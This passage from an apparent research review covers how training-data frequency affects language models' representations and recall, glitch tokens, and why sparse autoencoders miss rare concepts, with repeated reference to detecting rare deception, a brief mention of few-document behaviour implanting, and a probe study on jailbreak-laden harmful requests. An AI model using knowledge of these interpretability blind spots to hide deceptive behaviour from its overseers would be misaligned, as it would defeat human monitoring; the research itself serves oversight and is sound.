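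Frequency can also produce periodic patterns in how a model represents numbers without teaching it which numbers share a last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text in which they had altered the numbers. In one version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency. The model still developed waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how it represented numbers, and the frequencies contain the same periods. But the score of a linear probe for the last digit fell from 85 to chance, where chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100. When they instead swapped number sequences between texts, which separated numbers from their usual contexts, the score was 29. The model therefore needed context to learn which numbers shared a last digit.

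Fu and colleagues did not test logarithmic spacing, and Cacioli did not alter any training data. A direct test of whether frequency causes the spacing would be to train a model on text in which all numbers are equally common, while preserving their contexts as far as possible. If the logarithmic spacing remained, frequency could not be its main cause.

Logarithmic spacing in a model's representations of numbers is consistent with a code shaped by frequency, which gradient descent could produce even without a resource limit. The spacing alone does not show that frequency caused it or that the model relies on it. A model may also be able to use large numbers precisely even if the overall geometry represents them coarsely, because its answer may depend on digits or on a direction that contributes little to the distances between numbers. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change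 its activations and check whether its answers change as predicted.

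## How often a fact must appear before a language model represents and recalls it

A language model can represent a rare number precisely by combining common digits, but it has to learn a fact such as the name of a musician's mother from text. Researchers can estimate how often such a fact must appear by counting names in the training data. Their estimates range from about ten occurrences to several thousand, partly because they have used different models and different criteria for success.

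### Tokens that hardly appear in training

The simplest case is a single token. Before training a model, developers build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They usually build it from a separate, smaller body of text. A string that is common in that text but largely missing from the model's training data gets a token that hardly ever appears in training. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes fragments of usernames such as "TheNitrome".

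Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed measures that find such tokens from a model's weights. The prediction error changes a token's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it on entering the model, only when the token appears in the input. If it never appears, these numbers stay near their starting values or shrink towards zero. The token's direction in the output layer still changes, because every training step lowers the probability of tokens that did not come next. This pushes all unused tokens the same way, so their directions end up close together, much as rare classes merge in minority collapse. In OLMo, a language model with public training data, the measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

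Land and Bartolo then prompted models to repeat the most suspicious tokens. Typically, 0.1 to 1 per cent of a model's vocabulary failed, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability below 1 per cent. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to be a major cause. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, and only 10 of the 993 tokens tested failed. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 of 993 failed.

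A model may have learned about something but fail to recall it from the single token that names it. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a broader definition of failure, which includes misspelling a token or miscounting its characters. On average, about 15 per cent of tokens failed. Replacing each failing token with ordinary tokens for pieces of the same string corrected 85 per cent of the failures. One model described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, but correctly described it as an icon library when the name was split into pieces.

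### Grammar with rare words

Most rare words consist of several common tokens, so they avoid this problem. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests whether models apply grammar correctly to such words. It uses generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. The common words in these sentences occur roughly 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of English, and the rarest about 16 to 160 times per billion.

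Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but seven models without post-training still usually assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Their accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with common ones. A model that has learned to use "this" with singular nouns can apparently apply the rule to a noun that rarely appeared in its training data.

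Accuracy fell more when the answer depended on the particular word. To accept "Splicers weren't readjusted" and reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must distinguish "readjust", which takes an object, from "flounce", which normally does not. When White and Arase asked six models directly whether sentences were acceptable, accuracy on one set of passives fell from 91 to 76 per cent. Some of the decline came from ambiguous sentences. In a sample of constructions where accuracy had fallen, the drop shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points when they kept only pairs that at least two of three native speakers judged as intended.

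### When one linear map can stand in for a relation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother. Each fact links a subject to an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". The model computes the object from its representation of the subject through many nonlinear layers. For some relations, though, a single linear map approximates the whole computation:

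o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the model's representation of the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final representation from which it predicts the object. Merullo and colleagues estimated W by calculating how a small change in s would change o for each of eight subjects and averaging the results. The offset b is the average of what remains of o after the linear part is subtracted. If the relation is close to linear, the same W and b also work for other subjects.

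Their main measure, the causality score, tests whether the map can be used to control the model's answer. For example, they use the map to calculate how to edit the activations for "Miles Davis" so that the model outputs "guitar" as his instrument. The score is the share of such edits that produce the intended change, so, unlike a probe, it tests what the model uses.

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the block of text that a model processes at once. OLMo's developers published the data in training order, so the counts could be made for eight stages of training, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they had to count how often each pair appeared in the same document in the finished dataset.

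The causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Relations generally scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

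According to the model card *OLMo 7B 0424 hf*, OLMo-7B trained on 2.05 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or about 500 million sequences. The threshold of 1,000 is therefore about 2 in every million sequences. At the first stage, after 41 billion tokens, the model had seen about 10 million sequences, so the same count was about 100 in every million. Relations above the threshold had high scores at both stages despite this fiftyfold difference in share, so in these data the count predicts scores better than the share does.

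The thresholds are averages over all the facts in a relation, so a few famous pairs could raise the average while most pairs remain rare. A relation can also be nearly linear below the threshold, and a model can recall facts without a good linear map. When given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44 per cent, so judging by the linear map alone would underestimate the model's recall.

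Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) later found a weaker link with frequency in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They studied 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and measured how often the linear map gave the same answer as the model. This agreement had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with the object's frequency, and 0.74 with a measure of how strongly the subject's representation pointed to the answer before the prompt named any relation. They used a different success measure and counted documents instead of sequences, so their 0.46 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.82.

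Their results suggest that the number of possible answers also matters. The map matched the model for 92 per cent of landmarks when the answer was a continent, but for only 7 per cent of people when the answer was their mother. There are few continents, whereas nearly everyone in the dataset has a different mother.

### Estimating frequency from a model

If frequency in the training data affects how well a linear map works, the quality of the map should help estimate that frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to estimate how often an object appeared in the data. Its inputs were the language model's accuracy, the probability the language model gave to the right answer, and measures of how well the linear map worked.

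They fitted this regression to OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, using relations left out of the fitting. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a version without the linear-map measures and 31 per cent for always guessing the average. When they fitted it to GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49 per cent for the full version and 41 per cent for each alternative.

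Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method may give outsiders a rough idea of what an undisclosed dataset contains, but it is too imprecise to show whether the dataset includes a particular rare subject.

### How model size offsets rarity

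Larger models recall more rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the relevant entity, and Mallen and colleagues, who found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular entities. Smith and colleagues then measured model size and topic frequency together.

Researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged its relevance. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. In 37 of the 38 models, quality tended to be higher for topics with more works.

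For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points.

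If a topic is ten times rarer, log₁₀ S falls by 1 and the sum inside the curve falls by 0.46. To keep the same quality, log₁₀ P must rise by 0.46/1.48, or 0.31, which means about twice as many parameters. For example, the formula predicts that a model with 70 billion parameters will score 0.46 on a topic with 100,000 works, but only 0.35 on one with 10,000. A model would need about 143 billion parameters to score 0.46 on the rarer topic.

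Repeated doublings of parameter count compound, so rare topics can require far larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The paper's printed coefficients imply that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 33 trillion parameters, though the paper gives about 50 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used for the fit.

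Citation counts provide a second test of whether models learn the most frequently mentioned works first. If they do, a small model should mainly recall famous papers. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

*Predictable Confabulations* explains these results by comparing a signal with noise. The signal for a fact grows with its frequency, while interference from other facts shrinks as the model gets larger, and the model recalls a fact if its signal exceeds the interference. Several steps in this account are assumptions:

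- The signal grows as a power of the fact's frequency.
- The number of dimensions available for facts grows as a power of the number of parameters.
- A fact's frequency grows as a power of the number of works on its topic.
- Facts have directions that overlap about as much as random ones. Liu and colleagues' evidence for this covers only output layers.

The fit shows only the combined effect of these relationships, so it cannot test them individually. The S-shaped curve is a convenient way to keep the score between 0 and 1 and does not follow from the theory.

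The number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure of frequency too. A popular topic has more works to choose from, and a model asked to list any ten may pick the ones it knows best. So the formula describes recall well, but it doesn't show that interference limits recall. If gradient descent just learns rare facts later, larger models could still recall more of them by learning more from each example.

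### From correlation to experiment

Common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency, which makes correlations between frequency and recall hard to interpret. Texts may state common facts more clearly, or common facts may be easier to guess. For example, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to appear more often in OLMo 2's training data, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the more familiar name, without knowing the area of either.

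To show that frequency itself matters, researchers have to control it. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) invented biographies and divided the people in them into nine groups, which appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times but did not otherwise differ systematically. A model with about 40 million parameters, trained on web text mixed with these biographies, rarely learned facts that it saw eight times or fewer. Recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. This is strong evidence that repetition causes recall, at least for simple facts and very small models.

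The number of exposures a model needs also depends on its training method. Lu and Zhang repeated the experiment with less precise 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use to save computation. The model then needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text was only 2 per cent higher.

### Count and share

Repeating a fact more often in a fixed amount of text raises both its count and its share of the text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by inserting the same texts into training sets of different sizes. They randomly chose which passages, biographies and test questions to repeat, up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. When a text appeared the same number of times in both datasets, models trained on the smaller one memorised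 it better, so the share mattered as well as the count.

Forgetting may explain part of this. If a text appears sixteen times, its copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller dataset and 31 billion apart in the larger one. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget a text that appears early in training and does not appear again.

A model with limited capacity can fail to recall almost all the facts in a dataset, even when they are repeated often. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily once their share exceeded 30 per cent.

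Gu and colleagues argue that a small model gains more by using its capacity for web text until the biographies become common enough in the training data to be worth storing, which resembles the cutoff in reverse water-filling. They found that larger models start memorising biographies at a lower threshold. When they kept only a random subset of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, models memorised more people in total. Memorisation therefore depends on each fact's share of the training data as well as the whole subject's share.

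The table compares the main results.

| Work | Model | What the count covers | Sign of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | About 40 million parameters | Biographies of one person | First token of the answer is right | Recall rises between about 10 and 100 |
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Average co-occurrences in a sequence | Causality above 0.9 | About 1,000 |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-J | Average co-occurrences in a document | Causality above 0.9 | About 2,000 |
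| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-1B | Average co-occurrences in a sequence | Causality above 0.9 | About 4,000 |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million parameters | Repetitions of each biography | Whole answer is right | Almost no recall after about 3,000 |

The number of times a fact must appear varies by model. The fact's share of the training data matters most when the model is too small to store everything in its data, and perhaps also when so much other text comes between repetitions that the model forgets the fact. Researchers reported in 2025 that nearly the same number of documents can implant a behaviour in language models of very different sizes.

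### Repetition and variety

A model can learn a fact from repeated statements and still fail to produce it when asked in another way. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested facts that appeared in training only as statements. It used two formats that were absent from training, a list and a statement ending with a colon. When all the other facts were statements too, models completed 0 per cent of the tested facts in the list format and 2 per cent in the colon format. These figures rose to 38 and 72 per cent when 5 per cent of the other facts appeared as requests of various kinds, but only to 0.3 and 6 per cent when the same 5 per cent were paraphrased as further statements.

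The tested facts appeared no more often in the successful condition. The models had evidently stored many of them, but needed examples of other facts to learn how to retrieve the stored ones. A failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that a rare fact is missing from a model, especially if the question differs in form from the training text.

Varied wording also makes it harder to measure how often a model has seen a fact. An exact search misses a sentence if even its punctuation has changed, so its count is only a lower limit, as *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out. Counting co-occurrences of the fact's two entities catches paraphrases, but it includes texts that name both without stating the fact, and misses those that use a pronoun or another name. Wording also affects the model's accuracy. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters was more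 accurate about pairs of entities that its training text named explicitly.

### From facts to abstract concepts

Frequency is much harder to define for an abstract concept than for a fact. Merullo and colleagues also tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin or the kind of person who does a task. The correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.42, about half that for factual relations. They caution that the way co-occurrence was counted may explain the weaker correlation. A model can learn what a historian does from text that never contains both "historian" and "researching history".

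Deception is harder still, because a story can describe a lie without using any particular word for it. We cannot infer from the factual thresholds how many examples of deception a model needs. But abstract skills can also have thresholds. Gu and colleagues trained models on examples of calculating the slope between two points, with new numbers each time. As with biographies, the models failed almost completely when these examples made up too little of the data, but improved quickly once the share passed a certain level.

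An abstract concept may also need fewer examples of its own if it shares structure with common concepts, as rare words share the grammar of common words. To test this for deception, researchers would need to vary the number of training examples of one kind of lie while keeping the number for other kinds fixed.

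## Why sparse autoencoders find common concepts and miss rare ones

A probe can find a concept only if someone has thought of it and collected examples. To search a model without choosing concepts in advance, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the text that activates it. The dictionary has a limited number of entries and is learned from data, so it adds its own bias towards common concepts to any bias in the model. A concept can therefore be missing from the dictionary even if the model represents it.

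### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Olshausen co-authored, traces this history. Olshausen and Field described each small patch of a natural image as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, with most patterns absent from any one patch. The learned patterns were mainly short edges at particular positions and angles, like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. A sparse code keeps activity low, as Barlow's relay did, but does so by using many units that are each inactive most of the time.

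Classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of patterns separately for every input. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a trained encoder, which is much faster. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. From the model's activations x, the encoder computes a strength for each latent:

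f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder then multiplies each strength by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds the results:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts both parts to lower the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents at strengths 3 and 4 reproduce the activations exactly, and so does the third alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. Some newer designs have no such penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

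Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

### Why common features get latents first

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses how an autoencoder should divide its latents among features. In the paper's simplest case, every feature has its own direction at right angles to the others and a strength of 1 when present. Giving a feature a latent replaces a squared error of 1 with the penalty λ each time the feature appears. If the feature is present in a share p of inputs, the latent therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ).

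With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1, a latent for a feature that appears in 1 of every 1,000 tokens reduces the average loss per token by 0.0009, while a latent for a feature that appears in 1 of every million tokens reduces it by only 0.0000009. The best dictionary of N latents therefore covers only the N most common features.

A feature can also make up for being rare by being strong when present, as in reverse water-filling. But the loss has no term for how much a feature affects the model's answers or how much a researcher wants to find it, so a weak, rare feature gets no priority even if it is dangerous.

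Rare features are also slower to learn, even if the dictionary has room for them. Vafaii and colleagues show that the gradient that trains a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent fires. If the firing frequencies of a million latents followed Zipf's law, gradient descent would take at least a million times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the ratio is still at least 1,000.

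Researchers can test for this second problem by giving the autoencoder as many latents as there are features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on them. The most common features appeared in about 1 of 16 inputs and the rarest in about 1 of 316,000. All four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

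When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so unequal frequencies seem to account for most of its failures. The other three designs recovered almost none even then, so something besides rarity must also limit them.

Rarity can have the same effect on real data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder for bird photographs that had no proper latent for purple underparts, which few of the birds have. None of the four images retrieved for the concept showed purple underparts.

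### How large a dictionary a rare concept needs

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent. They used between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt that named it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. The team estimated frequency by searching for the concept's name in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. This method overcounts concepts whose names have other meanings, such as "lead".

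Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50 per cent likely to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table shows the approximate threshold this implies for each dictionary.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents | One over live latents, as occurrences per billion tokens |
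|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

A concept that appears 1,000 times in a billion tokens would therefore probably have a latent in all three dictionaries, one that appears 200 times only in the largest, and one that appears 10 times in none. The test for dead latents used only 10 million tokens, so it may have counted some working latents that rarely fire as dead. A latent that fires 83 times in a billion tokens has a 44 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

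By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65 per cent of latents died, as before, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. It would also need more training data. If each concept takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the amount of data would grow in proportion to the number of latents.

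Templeton and colleagues suggest that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. If concept frequencies follow it, a dictionary that covers the N most common concepts would have a frequency threshold proportional to 1/N. But they tested only concepts with unambiguous one-word names. Deception has no such name whose occurrences can be counted, and the rule may not apply to it in the same form.

Templeton and colleagues also caution that information about a concept can be present even when the concept has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. They found latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. The dictionary therefore lacked latents for boroughs that the model clearly had information about.

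*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives another reason for caution. A specialised latent can fire in place of a more general one on some text, which researchers call absorption. For example, a latent for a particular city might fire when that city is mentioned, while the latent for cities in general does not.

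### When one common feature takes most of the latents

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary split concepts that a smaller one already represents. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one latent represented San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two latents in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This splitting can be useful, but it leaves fewer latents for concepts that have none.

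The problem could be severe for feature manifolds, which are features that vary continuously along a curve or surface instead of being present or absent. The day of the year could be one, with the days arranged around a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each covering a shorter arc.

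Training can favour adding another latent for a common manifold over adding one for a rare concept, even if the extra latent reduces the manifold's error only slightly. Suppose a manifold is present in 1 of 10 tokens and another latent would reduce its error by one millionth. The average loss would fall by one ten-millionth. A latent that completely removed an error of 1 on a concept seen once in a billion tokens would lower the average loss by one billionth, only a hundredth as much.

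To work out the best allocation of latents, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the loss on a feature with n latents is n^−β. At the optimum, adding a latent to any feature must reduce the total loss by the same amount, so a feature that occurs with frequency p gets a number of latents proportional to p^(1/(1+β)). They also assumed that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). If β is larger than α, the number of features the autoencoder finds grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of latents that find a new feature falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an autoencoder with 100 times as many latents would find only about 29 times as many features.

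A single manifold can be enough to make a sparse autoencoder miss rare features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents represented the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the points in their experiments also varied in distance from the centre, as they may in real models, extra latents stopped improving the autoencoders early on. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency threshold falls as N^−(1+α) if β is larger than α and as N^−(1+β) if β is smaller. The threshold from the Claude 3 Sonnet coverage measurements is close to 1/N, which fits either case if the relevant exponent is small, so those measurements do not settle the question.

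### Training autoencoders for rare concepts

If an autoencoder misses a concept because the concept is rare in the training text, researchers can train it on text where the concept is more common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a few examples from a subject to retrieve similar passages from a large collection. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of text. They then train an existing general autoencoder further on the retrieved passages.

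Physics text has common and rare concepts of its own, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. Instead of averaging the losses L₁ to L_N of the examples in a batch, they used a tilted loss:

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ)).

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero, and it approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The ordinary average gives each example's gradient a quarter of the weight, but the tilted loss with t = 1 gives the fourth example's gradient 95 per cent. An autoencoder that ignores a rare concept tends to make large errors on examples that contain it, so the tilted loss gives those examples more weight in training.

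Muhamed and colleagues counted a physics token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. Training on retrieved physics text covered more of the rare tokens than further training on general web text, and tilting the loss shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. The drawbacks were a slightly higher average error in a small test model, more computation, and broader latents that give less precise control. The method also depends on good starting examples, which may be hard to find for a rare kind of deception.

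They then tested whether specialised latents were more useful. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its accuracy on the lowest-scoring of these four groups. The classifier scored 24.4 per cent before any removal, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9 per cent.

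| Autoencoder | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, made from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was small. With the full-sized dictionary, retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the difference. The specialised autoencoders in this test used the ordinary loss, and gender is not a rare concept in biographies. The result therefore shows that training on relevant text can produce more useful latents, but not that the method finds rare concepts well enough to control them.

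Changing the training rule can help without the need to choose a subject. Vafaii and colleagues divide out the effect of how often each latent fires, so that, under simplifying assumptions, rare and common latents learn at the same rate. They also replace the encoder with a step-by-step search, as in classical sparse coding. In a test with 16,384 artificial features and the same number of latents, their method detected the rarest quarter better than any other autoencoder they tried.

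On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, their method also improved more as the dictionary grew. With 524,288 latents, the best single latent identified a concept with an average accuracy of 78.9 per cent over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best competing design trained on the same amount of data. Their method needed about 6 million tokens to match published autoencoders trained on 8 billion, though each token took more computation. The concepts in these tasks were not chosen for their rarity, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from rare concepts.

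Another approach assigns groups of latents different target frequencies, including very low ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that one such method recovered every feature in an artificial dataset when its targets covered the features' true range of frequencies, but only 3.9 per cent when they did not. Suitable targets are hard to choose when looking for an unknown concept, because researchers usually don't know how often it occurs.

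### A model's features and a tool's features

A sparse autoencoder may lack a latent for a concept because the concept was rare in the language model's training data, so the model represents it weakly, or because it was rare in the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these causes because the two datasets were very similar. Muhamed and colleagues partly separated them in a physics experiment by keeping the language model fixed and changing only the autoencoder's text. The coverage of rare terms changed, so frequency in the autoencoder's data matters by itself. Researchers could measure how much the model's own data adds by training autoencoders in the same way on several models that had seen a concept different numbers of times.

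Conversely, a dictionary may have a latent for something the model does not use, because an autoencoder's loss rewards reconstructing whatever often varies in the activations, whether or not later layers depend on it. This concern is stronger when the training data is specialised. An autoencoder trained on thousands of stories about fraud would probably develop latents for different kinds of fraud story, even if the distinctions had no effect on the model's behaviour.

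A readable label on a latent is weak evidence that the model learned the concept, because some standard tests give similar scores to trained systems and partly or fully randomised ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which important parts stayed at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of how interpretable their latents were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On targeted changes to the model's answers, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders trained on randomised language models received similar average interpretability scores to those trained on real ones.

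There is also no single dictionary of latents for an autoencoder to find. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders with different random starting values or settings often learn different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder can perform well with much less data than researchers usually use, but that finding the same latents in another run takes more data. The type of encoder also matters, because each type can isolate only concepts whose activations have certain shapes, according to *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). A ReLU encoder, for instance, needs a flat boundary between a concept and everything else, so it can miss even a common concept if the boundary is curved.

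Defenders can point to experiments like that of Templeton and colleagues, who fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value. Claude then began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction can affect the output meaningfully, but weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because a large change can act through a route that the model does not otherwise use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where this happened. They recommend changing only the latent's contribution and keeping the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors do not distort the result. Even then, researchers need to check that the latent plays the same role in ordinary text.

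### Comparison with plain probes

For detecting a concept that someone can already name, a probe on the original activations may work better than a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on one set of requests and tested them on different requests, including some with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

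The plain linear probe scored over 0.999 on the new requests. Classifiers that used a single latent did much worse. Those that combined about 20 latents did well on requests like those in training but less well on the new ones. The team had expected a few interpretable latents to generalise better.

Rarity in the autoencoder's training data explains part of this result. The original autoencoders had not been trained on the model's chat responses, and further training on chat data closed about half the gap. Adding the classifiers' training requests made no clear difference, which suggests that missing data was not the only problem. Reconstruction also lost some information. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored 0.048 lower on the new requests with the original autoencoder, and 0.039 lower with the one trained further on chat. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may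 not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could not capture it with a few latents. The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but kept using the tool.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in their paper *Position* that such tests evaluate autoencoders on the wrong tasks. They accept that simpler methods are often better at detecting or controlling a known concept, but argue that autoencoders are valuable for discovering unknown ones. In Smith and colleagues' own work, for example, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before training the final probes.

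Later designs have not clearly overturned the results on known concepts. Peng and colleagues summarise a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers based on latents did not outperform those based on the original activations, even when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design improved only marginally on older autoencoders on these datasets. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced the weak classification results on artificial data built so that every feature had a direction, so the lack of a suitable direction in the model cannot be the only explanation.

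The case for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts is weakest for rare ones. Researchers who don't know what to look for depend on the autoencoder's dictionary, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from it. If they already have a concept in mind, they can train a probe instead. The probe has to find only one direction and doesn't have to share latents with more common concepts, but it still needs good examples, which are scarce for a rare concept.

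## What happens when toxic or hazardous text is added to or removed from pretraining

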